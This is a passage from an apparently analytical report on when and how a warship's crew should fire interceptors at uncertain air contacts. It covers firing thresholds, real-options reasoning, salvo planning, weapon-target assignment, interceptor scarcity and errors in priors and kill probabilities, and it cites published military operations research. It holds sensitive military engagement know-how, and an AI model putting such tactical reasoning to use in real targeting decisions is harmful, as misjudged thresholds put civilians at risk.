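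As the deadline nears, their boundary for taking the reward tends to c₀/(c₀ + c₁), where c₀ is the loss from taking a bad reward and c₁ the gain from taking a good one. Setting c₀ = W and c₁ = kM gives the static firing threshold from the last section. The result requires some conditions on how the rewards decay, which hold for a ship if k falls at a constant or growing percentage rate. The static threshold is therefore correct at the last opportunity to fire and generally too low before it. In several of their numerical examples, the boundary rises slowly for most of the available time and drops steeply just before the end. A crew following such a rule would seem very reluctant to fire and then suddenly become willing, with no change in the evidence.

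How early the crew should fire depends on how much delay lowers the kill probability. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) analyzes the extreme case of a test with a hard deadline and no benefit from finishing early. For evidence that follows a bell curve, the best such test never reaches a positive finding before the deadline. Likewise, a crew whose kill probability did not fall with delay would lose nothing by waiting until the last safe moment to fire. Waiting can even improve the chance of success. *Target Defense against Periodically Arriving Intruders* (2023) describes a mobile defender who does better by waiting for a position from which capture is certain than by engaging as early as possible, when the intruder still has room to evade.

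### What air-defence research has used

Research on air defence has applied these methods separately. *Weapon-Target Allocation and Scheduling for Air Defense with Time Varying Hit Probabilities* (Gülez, 2007) schedules shots whose chance of success changes as the targets approach, but treats every target as a threat. The intruders in the mobile-defender model are also known to be hostile. Almogi-Nadler and colleagues use sequential testing but do not assign losses to firing or holding fire.

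In *Naval Gunfire Support Under Uncertainty* (Keevers, 2017), a ship shells an enemy target without knowing how accurate its fire is. Each miss lowers the estimated chance of a hit, and the ship should withdraw once the drawbacks of another shot outweigh its expected gain. With several similar targets, the ship should keep firing for longer, because early shots also indicate how likely later ones are to hit. Keevers solves this case by working backwards, much as in the recursion above. But the ship is learning about its own guns and already knows that the targets are hostile.

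None of these studies models an uncertain identity, a falling kill probability and an irreversible shot together. The recursion for the ship combines established methods, but nobody has validated the combination against real engagements.

### Waiting as an option

Economists have studied the same problem in decisions about land and investment. Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when an action is irreversible and more information is coming. They called the missing amount quasi-option value. In the worked example in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, the owner of a forest can clear it for farming now or wait a period to learn how valuable the forest is. Clearing it after the wait yields 140 whether or not the forest proves valuable. Keeping it yields 320 if it does and 60 if it does not. An owner who waits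 can therefore choose the better result in each case, but clearing the forest at once removes that choice.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated how much waiting is worth to a firm that can pay a fixed sum for a project at any time. Once the firm pays, it gives up the right to decide later, so the expected benefit has to exceed the cost by a margin. Under assumptions they call surprisingly reasonable, the firm should wait until the benefit is twice the cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book brought this approach, known as real options, to a wide audience.

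The two traditions define the value of waiting differently. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the parts, and his definitions fit the running example at p = 0.81, with one more report to come:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from firing now instead of never | 81 − 73.2 | 7.8 |
| Simple option value: the crew may fire later but learns nothing | 81 − 77.25 | 3.75 |
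| Quasi-option value: the crew also learns from the report | 77.25 − 32.0 | 45.2 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value | 73.2 − 32.0 | 41.2 |

By Traeger's rule, the crew should fire now only if the gain in the first row exceeds the sum of the next two. The gain is 7.8 and the sum is 49, so the crew should wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value is that sum minus the gain from firing now, and it equals the value of waiting calculated earlier.

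Waiting can be worse than firing now even when the quasi-option value is positive. At p = 0.96, with the same single report to come, the quasi-option value is 3.6 because the report might still prevent a wrong engagement. But the expected loss is 31.2 from firing now and 32.4 from waiting. The weaker shot after waiting adds more expected loss than the report removes, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero.

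Like the investor, a crew following the earlier table requires a margin before acting while more reports are still to come. With three reports to come, it fires only when the expected loss a shot would prevent is more than ten times the expected loss it would cause. The required ratio falls to 5.5 with one report left and to 1 at the last opportunity. The first two ratios are well above the investor's factor of two because the imaginary crew's next report is very informative and the crew loses little by waiting for it.

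### Where the comparison with investment fails

Campbell and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to an American call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price at any time up to an expiry date. The odds of attack, scaled by kM/W, take the place of the share price. More informative evidence acts like a more volatile share, because the odds may move further before the crew has to commit. This is why a better sensor can be a reason to fire later. The falling kill probability acts like a dividend that the holder misses by waiting to buy, and without dividends the holder would have no reason to buy before the expiry date.

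The mathematics matches that of finance, but the circumstances differ enough to make a financial rule of thumb dangerous at sea. An investor who waits usually loses only income. McDonald and Siegel's main formula assumes that the opportunity lasts forever, so the boundary for acting stays constant over time. They note that a known expiry date generally rules out an exact formula, so the problem has to be solved numerically by working backwards from that date. A defender's option always expires, perhaps within 20 seconds, and a constant boundary would be too strict at the end. In the example, a crew that insisted on p = 0.975 at the last opportunity would let through attackers it ought to engage.

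McDonald and Siegel also consider a project whose value may suddenly drop to zero, for instance because a rival introduces a better product. This risk has the same effect as a higher interest rate and makes the firm invest sooner. A missile that may hit before the next report similarly pressures a ship to act sooner, but the ship may lose its crew rather than just an opportunity.

Climate policy is a closer parallel. The OECD points out that money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable and that warming during a delay may be irreversible too, and concludes that the calculation has to include both. Being slow to do what cannot be undone doesn't clearly favor either choice when a crew faces an irreversible loss either way. Waiting has value for the crew only while it leaves a useful shot available and evidence that could change the decision is still arriving. W already accounts for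 the fact that a missile cannot be recalled, so once either condition fails, that fact is no further reason to hold fire.

Unlike the market an investor faces, an attacker may try to make the defender wait too long by flying like an airliner. The recursion assumes that the reliability of reports is fixed, so it overstates the value of waiting when an opponent can corrupt the reports.

### Warnings, closer inspection and manoeuvre

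Besides waiting for more sensor data, a crew can call the contact on the radio, send an aircraft to look at it, or change course. These actions are mostly reversible, and each can give the crew more evidence, more time, or both.

Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025) formalize this choice in *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation*. At each step the decision-maker picks one of several tests whose costs vary at random, and may abandon a test that is taking too long. An abandoned test yields no result. If the cost becomes known only after the result has arrived, being able to abandon a test does not reduce the expected total cost. A crew waiting for a radio reply, however, can track the time as it passes, so it can set a limit on its wait.

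A radio warning is useful as evidence only if harmless and attacking contacts respond differently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of harmless aircraft answer or turn away in time and that 5% of attackers do the same to appear harmless. At p = 0.81, with the kill probability falling to 0.75 while the crew waits for an answer, a warning reduces the expected loss from 73.2 to 46.1. If only 20% of harmless aircraft respond, because the other pilots are listening to a different frequency or do not realise that the call is for them, the warning reduces the loss only to 68.9.

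As with IFF, silence is weak evidence. In the first case it raises p from 0.81 to 0.91, and in the second only to 0.84. A crew that takes an unanswered warning as proof of hostility assumes that nearly every harmless pilot would have heard it, understood it and replied. Repeating the call on the same frequency helps little, since a pilot who could not hear the first call probably cannot hear the next. A call on another frequency, or one that gives the aircraft's position and course, is more likely to produce new information.

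Closer inspection usually needs another aircraft. In the air-defence simulation in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019), the command centre responds to heavy jamming by sending interceptor aircraft to investigate a suspected target. Even a direct look can fail to identify an aircraft correctly. In Ralston's invented figures for visual observation, the observer identifies half of the aircraft correctly, gets a tenth wrong and cannot identify the remaining 40%. With those figures, a look that took as long as the third report would reduce the expected loss at p = 0.81 to 54.8, whereas the report would reduce it to 32.0. Inspection also takes minutes, so it suits an aircraft at high altitude but is too slow for a sea-skimming missile.

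Turning away gains a ship little time against a fast threat. Moving away at 30 knots (about 15 m/s) adds about five seconds to the 92-second approach of a missile flying at 300 m/s, and half a second for a missile covering the same distance at 900 m/s. Against an aircraft 100 km away flying at 250 m/s, it gains about 25 seconds, which may be enough for another radio call. Turning can also produce evidence. An airliner on a fixed route has no reason to follow a ship that changes course, so a contact becomes more suspicious if it keeps adjusting its heading towards the ship and less suspicious if it flies straight on.

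These actions have drawbacks even though the crew can reverse them. A radio call reveals the ship's position to anyone listening, a turn may point the best weapons away from the contact, and an approaching fighter may frighten a harmless pilot into behaving oddly. The actions also help less when other evidence would provide much of the same information. If the independent third report is coming anyway, adding a radio warning that 60% of harmless aircraft would heed reduces the expected loss only from 32.0 to 31.3. If the third report would merely repeat a fault in the first two, the same warning reduces the expected loss of waiting from 77.3 to 46.1, because the contact's response doesn't depend on the faulty sensor.

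## How do several shots and several threats change the decision?

A warship usually carries dozens of interceptors and may face several attackers at once. Besides deciding whether to fire, the crew has to choose how many to fire, which attacker to aim each one at, and how many to keep for later.

### Firing together or looking in between

Suppose the crew has two interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7. If it fires both together, it always uses two interceptors, and the attacker survives only if both miss. The probability of that is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the crew stops the attacker with probability 0.91. With shoot-look-shoot, the crew fires one, observes the result, and fires the second only if the first missed. The probability of stopping the attacker is still 0.91, but the crew needs the second interceptor only 30% of the time, so it uses 1.3 on average.

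This saving depends on having time to assess one shot before firing the next. Suppose that each assessment takes five seconds and the other assumptions of the earlier time budget still hold. The ship can then fire five interceptors one after another at a missile flying at 300 m/s, but only two at a missile flying at 900 m/s. If a person takes 15 seconds to approve the first shot at the faster missile, there is no time to assess that shot and fire a second. The crew would have to fire both interceptors together to reach 0.91.

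The look can also be wrong. If the first interceptor misses but the crew believes it has destroyed the attacker, it doesn't fire the second. If this happens after 10% of misses, the attacker's chance of getting through rises from 9% to 11.1%. The average number of interceptors used falls from 1.30 to 1.27, so the crew appears to be shooting more efficiently. If the crew instead believes that 10% of destroyed attackers are still coming, it wastes interceptors, using 1.37 on average, but the attacker's chance of getting through stays at 9%.

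A second interceptor does little to lower the certainty needed before firing. It raises k from 0.7 to 0.91, which lowers the static firing threshold from 0.81 to 0.77 if W stays at 300 and leaves it unchanged if W rises in proportion to k.

But extra interceptors can give the crew more time for identification. Suppose the running example has reached p = 0.81 after two "hostile" reports, but with k = 0.7 for each interceptor and W fixed at 300. The crew has time either for two shots with a look between them or for one more report followed by a single launch.

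| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Fire one now, look, fire again if it missed | 64.3 |
| Wait for the report, then fire one if it is "hostile" | 35.7 |
| Wait for the report, then fire two together if it is "hostile" | 20.4 |

The last plan uses slightly more interceptors on average than the first, about 1.5 compared with 1.3. It gives the crew the protection of two shots and avoids nine in ten wrong engagements.

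### Planning several rounds ahead

Researchers usually model repeated shooting as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a loss or reward for each step. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For a ship under attack, the state might be the numbers of attackers still flying, interceptors left and opportunities left to fire. The backward recursion used earlier for a single uncertain contact also solves this problem.

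Suppose a crew faces two attackers with three interceptors, k = 0.7, and two opportunities to fire. At the last opportunity, firing one interceptor leaves an expected 0.3 attackers if one remains and 1.3 if two remain. If the crew fires one interceptor at each attacker at the first opportunity, both survive with probability 0.09, exactly one survives with probability 0.42, and neither survives with probability 0.49. The expected number that get through is therefore 0.09 × 1.3 + 0.42 × 0.3, or about 0.24. If the crew had to fire all three interceptors at once, two at one attacker and one at the other, an expected 0.39 attackers would get through. Checking the results of the first two shots before firing again also leaves the third interceptor unused 49% of the time.

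Soland (1987), in *Optimal Terminal Defense Tactics When Several Sequential Engagements are Possible*, solved a problem of this kind for a site attacked by ballistic missile warheads. The warheads arrive together, so the defender knows how many there are. Soland found the tactics that minimise the expected fraction of the site destroyed, for each number of warheads, interceptors and engagements remaining. An extension calculates the smallest stock of interceptors that gives a chosen level of protection.

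Glazebrook and Washburn (2004) reviewed such models in *Shoot-look-shoot*, treating them as variants of a single Markov decision process. The shooter usually tries to maximise the average number or value of targets killed. The variants differ in whether the shooter has perfect information about the targets and whether the number of shots is limited.

### How many interceptors to fire at each opportunity

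Atkinson and Kress (2025), in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, consider identical attackers that arrive one at a time. The defender has a fixed number of opportunities to fire at each attacker and sees the result of each salvo (the interceptors fired together) before firing the next. They judge a firing plan by the expected number of "leakers" (attackers that get through) and the expected number of interceptors used. They call a plan efficient if no other plan with the same number of opportunities does better on both.

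As long as the defender doesn't run out of interceptors, an attacker's chance of leaking depends only on the maximum number of interceptors the plan allows against it. With four interceptors and k = 0.7, that chance is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, however the defender groups them into salvos. The grouping determines how many interceptors the defender expects to use. The next table applies their formulas to five plans. Unlike their model, its last column assumes that after 10% of the salvos that miss, the crew wrongly believes it has destroyed the attacker and stops firing.

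| Interceptors in each salvo | Expected number used, with accurate looks | Leak probability, with accurate looks | Leak probability, with 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 3, then 1 | 3.03 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 2, then 2 | 2.18 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1, then 3 | 1.90 | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| 1, then 1, then 2 | 1.48 | 0.8% | 4.5% |

If its looks are accurate, the defender should fire a small salvo first, because it will probably never need the later ones. Atkinson and Kress prove that in an efficient plan no salvo is smaller than the one before it, and that the defender should use every opportunity if it has enough interceptors. When k is high enough, the best plan is to fire one interceptor at each opportunity before the last, and all the rest at the last. With five interceptors and three opportunities, a k of 0.5 is high enough.

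Templin (2021), in *Optimizing VLS Firing Policy*, lists "shoot-shoot-look-shoot-shoot" among the common firing policies. This policy, the table's third plan, uses 15% more interceptors than firing one and then three. But the ranking by number of attackers that get through changes when the looks are unreliable. With the 10% error, one-then-three lets through more than twice as many attackers as two-then-two, because it depends more on noticing that the first salvo missed. Atkinson and Kress consider it reasonable to treat damage reports for interceptors as perfect, and Templin, whose thesis they supervised, makes the same assumption. Their preference for small early salvos therefore needs separate evidence on how often crews mistake a miss for a hit.

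The first look saves far more interceptors than the second. With four interceptors, one look cuts the expected number used from 4.00 to 1.90, and a second cuts it only to 1.48. Atkinson and Kress found the same pattern in calculations with 100 interceptors and between 10 and 20 attackers. They conclude that a defender should invest in radar and control systems good enough to allow one look, but that paying for more looks may not be worthwhile.

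In an attack large enough to empty the magazine, the defender should never fire more than one interceptor at the same attacker at a time, because a second hit is wasted. With 100 interceptors and a kill probability of k = 0.7 per shot, the defender stops 70 attackers on average by firing single shots, but only about 46 by firing in pairs.

The attacker partly controls how many looks the defender gets. Launching from close range gives the defender less time to respond but makes the launchers easier to find and attack, so they may fire fewer missiles. In one of Atkinson and Kress's examples with k = 0.7, the attacker can fire an average of 6 missiles from short range or 18 from long range. It does better from long range, even though the defender then has three opportunities to fire instead of one.

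### Jamming, decoys and lasers

A ship can also defeat an attacker without using an interceptor. Atkinson and Kress add jamming, decoys and directed-energy weapons such as lasers to their model and treat them as "soft" measures that never run out. These act before each salvo, and the crew fires only if the attacker still appears to be coming. A jammed missile may take time to veer off course, so the crew may waste interceptors on it. The model includes this error but assumes that the crew never mistakes a live attacker for a defeated one.

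Suppose a jammer defeats an attacker half the time before each of two salvos, the crew recognises each success at once, and k is again 0.7. Firing one interceptor at each opportunity uses an average of 0.58 interceptors per attacker, while skipping the first opportunity and firing two at the second uses 0.50. Both plans let 2.3% of attackers through, compared with 9% for shoot-look-shoot without the jammer. If the jammer worked only 40% of the time, firing at both opportunities would use slightly fewer interceptors than waiting.

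In general, the more effective the soft measure, the longer the crew should hold its interceptors back. With three opportunities to fire, the crew should skip the first if the soft measure is effective enough, and save all its interceptors for the last if the soft measure is more effective still. When interceptors are very reliable, skipping the first opportunity makes sense even with a less effective soft measure, because a single interceptor fired at the second will probably be enough. But saving everything for the last then requires a more effective soft measure, because one large salvo would usually waste interceptors. In Atkinson and Kress's calculations, how quickly the crew recognises a success has little effect on when to skip an opportunity, as long as it recognises at least half of the successes immediately. If the attack is going to exhaust the magazine, the crew should give the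 soft measure as much time as possible to work and fire a single interceptor at the last opportunity.

Holding back also gives the crew time to find out whether the contact is attacking at all, a benefit the model leaves out. This favours decoys and jamming, which do little damage if the contact is harmless. A laser powerful enough to destroy an attacker can also bring down a harmless aircraft, so firing one has to meet the same kind of threshold as firing an interceptor, even though it uses no ammunition.

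The plan of firing everything at the last opportunity also depends on two assumptions that may not hold in practice. Atkinson and Kress assume that k stays the same throughout, but an interceptor's performance often varies with range. They also assume that jammers and interceptors work independently, but jamming can throw a ship's own interceptors off course. They treat that interference as a separate case, in which the ship has to jam either before it starts firing or after it has finished.

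### Dividing fire among several attackers

Attackers that arrive together compete for the same shots. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, model a defender that can fire a fixed number of interceptors in each round and learns only at the end of the round which attackers it has stopped. Some attackers are harder to hit than others. The defender may have one of three objectives:

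- to clear all the attackers in the shortest expected time
- to maximise the chance of clearing them all by a deadline
- to maximise the expected number of useful shots before a deadline, where a shot is wasted if an earlier one in the same round has already stopped its target

These objectives can require different choices. Suppose the defender has four shots for two attackers, and each shot has a 0.3 chance of destroying the harder target or a 0.6 chance of destroying the easier one. Firing two shots at each gives a 43% chance of stopping both in this round, while firing three at the harder target and one at the easier gives 39%. But the second plan wastes fewer shots, since the expected number of useful shots is 3.19, compared with 3.10 for the first.

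Each additional attacker doubles the number of possible sets of survivors, so an exact solution soon becomes impractical. Chen and colleagues therefore test simple rules that ignore how many rounds remain. "Fair allocation" spreads the shots as evenly as possible over the surviving attackers and needs no estimate of how hard each one is to hit. Two "greedy" rules use such estimates. One maximises the chance of stopping every attacker in the current round, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for the first two objectives. The other maximises the number of useful shots in the current round, and they recommend it for the third.

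Fair allocation is optimal for all three objectives when the attackers are equally hard to hit, or when the defender has at most two shots per round. In tests with two to seven attackers that varied in how hard they were to hit, fair allocation's average result was never more than 15% worse than the optimum. The recommended greedy rule typically came within 1% of the optimum.

The guarantees are weaker than these averages. The greedy rule for useful shots always achieves at least 63% of the best possible number. The greedy rule for clearing all attackers can do arbitrarily badly when the deadline is two or more rounds away and many easy attackers are mixed with many extremely hard ones, because it spends too many early shots making sure of the easy ones.

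A defender that plans several rounds ahead can leave an attacker alone in the first round, which may seem reckless. In one example, the defender has three rounds with three shots in each, and faces three attackers that a single shot stops with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. To have the best chance of stopping all of them in time, it should first fire two shots at the hardest attacker to stop, one at the next hardest and none at the easiest. The easiest can wait because one later shot will probably stop it. This makes sense only if no attacker can hit the ship before the shared deadline, as the main model assumes.

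The model also assumes that the defender fires at full capacity in every round until no attackers remain. It can therefore be used to compare ways of dividing shots, but not to represent a crew that saves interceptors for later attacks.

### Matching weapons to targets

Most ships have several kinds of weapon, each better against some targets than others. Choosing which weapon to use on which target is called the weapon-target assignment problem. In its basic form, each target has a value, each weapon has a known probability of killing each target, and the aim is to minimise the expected value of the surviving targets.

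Dealing with targets one at a time can give poor results. Suppose an interceptor stops missile A with probability 0.8 and missile B with probability 0.7, while a gun stops A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.2. A crew that deals with A first and gives it the better weapon has only the gun left for B, and stops 1.0 missiles on average. Using the gun on A and the interceptor on B stops an average of 1.4.

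Laird (2016), in *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats in Real-Time*, criticised existing ship systems for this kind of piecemeal choice, saying that they concentrated on the most urgent threat and the first available weapon, and that separate weapons did not communicate. Laird, then a US Navy lieutenant at the Naval Postgraduate School, built a program called Athena to recommend a plan for all the weapons together.

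Athena first discards impossible pairings, such as a target outside a weapon's range or firing arc, and then scores the rest. The score rises with the threat's potential for damage, its chance of hitting the ship and the weapon's kill probability, and it falls with the time to spare. An optimiser chooses the set of pairings with the highest total score, using at most one weapon per target and no more ammunition than the ship has. It also plans for two later periods, so it can reserve a weapon for a target that is still out of range. Athena assumes that every shot succeeds, but a target that survives would appear again the next time the program runs.

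In the main test, a ship with two missile launchers and two Phalanx guns faced 13 targets in the air, on the surface and under water. Laird's abstract gives a solution time of about two seconds on an ordinary laptop, but the average in the detailed results is 3.0 seconds, of which the optimisation took 2.3. With eight weapons and 150 targets, the program took 16 seconds, mostly to screen and score the pairings.

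No crew could compare the alternatives in that time. Laird counts more than 600 billion possible sets of pairings for four weapons and 13 targets. That figure matches the number of ways to choose 13 of the 52 possible weapon-target pairings, which includes plans that leave some targets out. Even if each target must get exactly one weapon, about 67 million plans remain.

Assignment therefore suits automation. The inputs are mostly numbers that sensors and weapons already produce, officers can agree on the objective beforehand, and a computer can search the combinations in seconds. The general problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case efficiently, but a ship needs only a good plan in time. In Laird's prototype, the slowest step would have been the operator typing in all the data by hand.

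The quality of the plan depends on the accuracy of the threat levels it starts from. Athena's scoring formula cubes a threat level between 0 and 3, so a target at level 3 counts 27 times as much as an otherwise identical one at level 1. If someone enters an airliner as a level 3 threat, the program will assign it the best available weapon. Laird would require an operator's approval in almost all cases and allow full automation only where nearly every contact is hostile. Approval is needed elsewhere because many harmless vessels pass through the areas where warships operate.

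### How scarcity raises the firing threshold

Soland, Atkinson and Kress, Templin, and Chen and colleagues all assume that the defender knows every contact is attacking. The problems that Glazebrook and Washburn review likewise begin with a collection of targets. Laird's program can accept a contact marked as no threat, but that judgement is an input. None of these models includes W, the loss from a wrong engagement, so a crew cannot use them to decide whether to fire at an uncertain contact. They can, however, be used to calculate the value of keeping the interceptor, which the static firing threshold has so far left out.

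This reserve value, R, is the expected loss the ship would avoid later by keeping the interceptor. Atkinson and Kress's recursion gives the expected number of future leakers for any number of interceptors left. R is M times the increase in expected future leakers when the ship has one fewer interceptor.

Firing uses up the interceptor whether or not the contact is attacking, so R adds to the expected loss from firing in both cases:

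fire: p(1 − k)M + (1 − p)W + R

hold fire: pM

The crew should fire only if

p > (W + R) / (W + kM)

In the running example, k is 0.8 and M is 100, so firing an interceptor at a contact that is certainly an attacker prevents an expected loss of 80. If there is a one-in-four chance that the ship will later lack an interceptor for such an attacker because it fired this one, R is 20. The table gives the threshold for several values of this chance, with W = 300 and with W = 30, which represents a much less serious wrong engagement.

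| Chance of needing this interceptor later | R | Threshold if W = 300 | Threshold if W = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 8 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 20 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 40 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With W = 300, even a 10% chance narrowly rules out firing after two "hostile" reports, because the threshold rises to 0.811 and p is 0.810. Scarcity makes more difference when W is small. A crew that has little fear of killing anyone by mistake, and would otherwise fire freely at suspicious drones, has to become much more selective as its magazine empties.

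Some attackers may not be worth an interceptor. If a small drone would cause a loss of only 20, firing an interceptor at it prevents an expected loss of 16. With R at 20, the crew should hold its interceptors even when certain that the drone is attacking, and use a gun, a jammer or a decoy instead. An enemy can exploit this by first sending cheap drones that either draw interceptors or get close to the ship.

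The crew can also use the reserve value, R, to choose between shoot-look-shoot and firing two interceptors together. With the 10% error in this section's first example, looking before the second shot adds 2.1 to the expected loss from an attacker but saves 0.73 interceptors on average. Shoot-look-shoot is therefore better whenever R is above about 2.9, if there is time for it.

Atkinson and Kress put the price of an interceptor at between $2 million and $10 million, often several orders of magnitude more than the price of the weapon it destroys. R differs from this purchase price because a commander at sea cannot buy another interceptor during an attack. Templin describes American warships and submarines with 80 to 122 launch cells. Most cells hold a single missile, and interceptors share the cells with weapons for attacking ships and land targets. Reloading requires a voyage of several days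 to and from a port. After firing cruise missiles at Syria in 2017, the destroyer USS Porter took six days to return to its base in Spain to reload.

R therefore changes during a deployment even if the evidence about a contact does not. It is high when a ship has few interceptors and its crew expects more attacks, and close to zero when the ship is about to reload and the crew expects no further attack before then. A fixed threshold in automatic mode would not reflect these changes unless the crew updated it as the magazine emptied.

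## What happens when the model's numbers are wrong?

The calculations so far treat p, W, M and k as known, but a real crew has only estimates. Some errors in these estimates don't change the decision, but others lead a crew that follows the rule exactly to fire at a contact that is probably harmless.

### Starting from the wrong prior

In the running example, 5% of contacts are attacking. Suppose a crew expects an attack and assumes 50%. After one "hostile" report it calculates p = 0.90 and fires, although the correct probability is 0.32. As calculated earlier, firing after one report raises the total expected loss over 2,000 contacts from 9,220 to 59,800.

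A smaller error may do no harm. A crew with any prior between 0.044 and 0.29 needs exactly two "hostile" reports to pass the static firing threshold, so a crew that assumed 0.25 would act just like one that knew the true prior was 0.05. A prior that is too low can also be harmful, because a crew that assumes 0.005 needs four reports and may not have time for them.

Priors are hard to check because they rest partly on guesses about intentions. Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report for Australia's defence science agency, sorts the evidence about a threat into proximity, capability and intent. Sensors provide much of the evidence for the first two, but judgements of intent are largely subjective and depend on the political climate and the ship's location. A tense crew can easily count the political climate twice, once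 in the prior and again when it reads an ambiguous turn as aggressive. Investigators suspected that expectation had distorted what the crew of the USS Vincennes saw.

### Evidence that repeats itself

Two "hostile" reports raise p to 0.81 only if they err independently. If the second repeats the first one's error, p stays at 0.32. Suppose the second report copies the first with probability c and is otherwise independent. Its likelihood ratio is then

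(0.9 + 0.1c) / (0.1 + 0.9c)

| Chance that the second report copies the first | Its likelihood ratio | p after two "hostile" reports | Harmless contacts engaged, of 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0.81 | 19 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 0.69 | 36 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 0.61 | 53 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.32 | 190 |

A 1.5% chance that the second report copies the first is enough to bring p below the threshold. Even occasional copying exposes to engagement many harmless contacts that an independent second report would have cleared.

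Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, borrows a test for knowledge from the philosopher Robert Nozick, under which a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. A crew can ask whether its display would look the same if the contact were an airliner. If it would, the likelihood ratio is 1, however many reports arrive. Devitt also describes a drone that normally checks a target in several ways but then loses communications. Its own camera images may not be enough to justify an attack, so the drone may have to withdraw even though no remaining source contradicts the identification.

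### Who sets the losses?

With M = 100 and k = 0.8, the static firing threshold is 0.56 if W is 100, 0.79 if W is 300 and 0.93 if W is 1,000. These thresholds are easier to argue about as counts, because a crew firing at the threshold accepts one wrong engagement for every W/(kM) attackers it engages, which is 1.25, 3.75 or 12.5 respectively. Anyone who thinks engaging four attackers could not justify shooting down one airliner is assuming a W above 300.

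A captain choosing W and M would not be impartial, being responsible for the crew whose lives make up much of M. The airline passengers bear much of W and have no say. The risk of war falls on whole countries, and a captain can neither estimate it well nor accept it on their behalf. These are reasons for governments to set the ratio between W and M in advance through rules of engagement, which, as Farrell notes, already determine how confident a crew must be in an identification. A government may also favour its own sailors over foreign passengers, though the law of armed conflict protects civilians whatever value a navy puts on them.

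The captain has to keep some discretion over M. Hammond points out that the danger a contact poses depends on the mission and defences of the ship it threatens, so M differs between ships and from day to day. But the threshold depends only on the ratio of W to kM, so a captain who is free to raise M can cancel any minimum that a government sets for W.

### Kill probabilities from simulation and from combat

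Analysts often estimate k by simulation. In *Poker*, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2025) did this for a radar-guided missile that one aircraft fires at another. They simulated 10 million launches at different heights, speeds, distances and angles, which took about 40 days. For each launch, they calculated how close the missile came to the target and used a model of the warhead's fragments to convert that distance into a kill probability. They then trained three kinds of machine-learning model to predict this probability from the launch conditions. The best, a neural network, was off by 2.3 percentage points on average. Some of its predictions were much further out, since a measure that gives more weight to large errors came to 7.2 points.

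The test launches came from the same simulator as the training launches, so these figures measure how well the network imitates the simulator, not how closely the simulator matches combat. A pilot cannot know how soon the target will react or how sharply it will turn, so the team took both values from experts. The simulated target waits 15 to 30 seconds and then turns away, and a separate group of experts judged whether this was realistic. The simulation leaves out changing weather and worn equipment. The team lists electronic warfare, data from real training launches and tests of the model's practical value as future work.

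In the running example, an error of 2.3 points in k moves the firing threshold by about half a percentage point. If the real k were half the simulated one, the threshold would rise from 0.79 to 0.88. The difference between the simulated and real k, which nobody has measured, could therefore matter far more than the error the team reports.

Combat records rarely measure k. *Iskander* (2025), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, examines the Russian ballistic missiles fired at Ukraine between September 2022 and October 2025. Ukraine intercepted 227 of 939, or 24%, but stopped none in 273 of the 345 attacks. Ukraine relies on the American Patriot system against such missiles, and many targets had no Patriot battery nearby, so the 939 include missiles that nobody could shoot at.

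The outcomes within an attack were also linked. Between June and September 2025, Ukraine intercepted 37% of these missiles, and in one attack it shot down all eight. If each missile had had an independent 37% chance of being stopped, all eight would be shot down in only about one in 2,600 attacks of that size. The same problem affects a ship that fires two interceptors together. With k = 0.7, the crew stops the attacker with probability 0.91 only if the misses are independent. If whatever makes the first interceptor miss also makes the second miss, the probability stays at 0.7.

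Interception rates can change within weeks. OSW, a Polish research institute, reported that the rate fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September, after Russia began using modified missiles. RUSI thought steeper flight paths or better decoys might explain the decline, but found no conclusive evidence for either.

Supply also affects the interception rate for ballistic missiles. *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show* (2026), a Bloomberg analysis in The Straits Times, found that Ukraine's rate had tended to improve around the time of announced Patriot deliveries. Ukraine's Defence Ministry put the rate at 40% for June 2026, according to *Air defense intercepted nearly 5,300 missiles and drones in June, almost 90%* (2026). On the night of 5 July, Ukraine stopped none of 29 missiles. From September to November the rate was 8%, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's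 *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

A commander who used that 8% as k would get a threshold of 0.97 and might hold fire with a loaded, working battery. A high success rate from elsewhere is an equally poor guide to k. *More Than 90% of Iranian Missiles Intercepted* (2026), from the American advocacy institute JINSA, describes a JINSA report whose headline rate combines missiles with drones, which are a different kind of target.

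### Opponents who adapt

An attacker that resembles harmless traffic weakens the evidence against it. Suppose such attackers produce a "hostile" report 30% of the time instead of 90%, while harmless contacts still produce one 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a "hostile" report falls from 9 to 3, so two reports raise p only to 0.32. A crew that has not noticed the change still calculates 0.81 and fires. Over 2,000 contacts, it engages 9 of the 100 attackers and 19 harmless contacts. Its total expected loss is 14,980, compared with 10,000 if it never fired. A "harmless" report also divides the odds of attack by only about 1.3 instead of 9.

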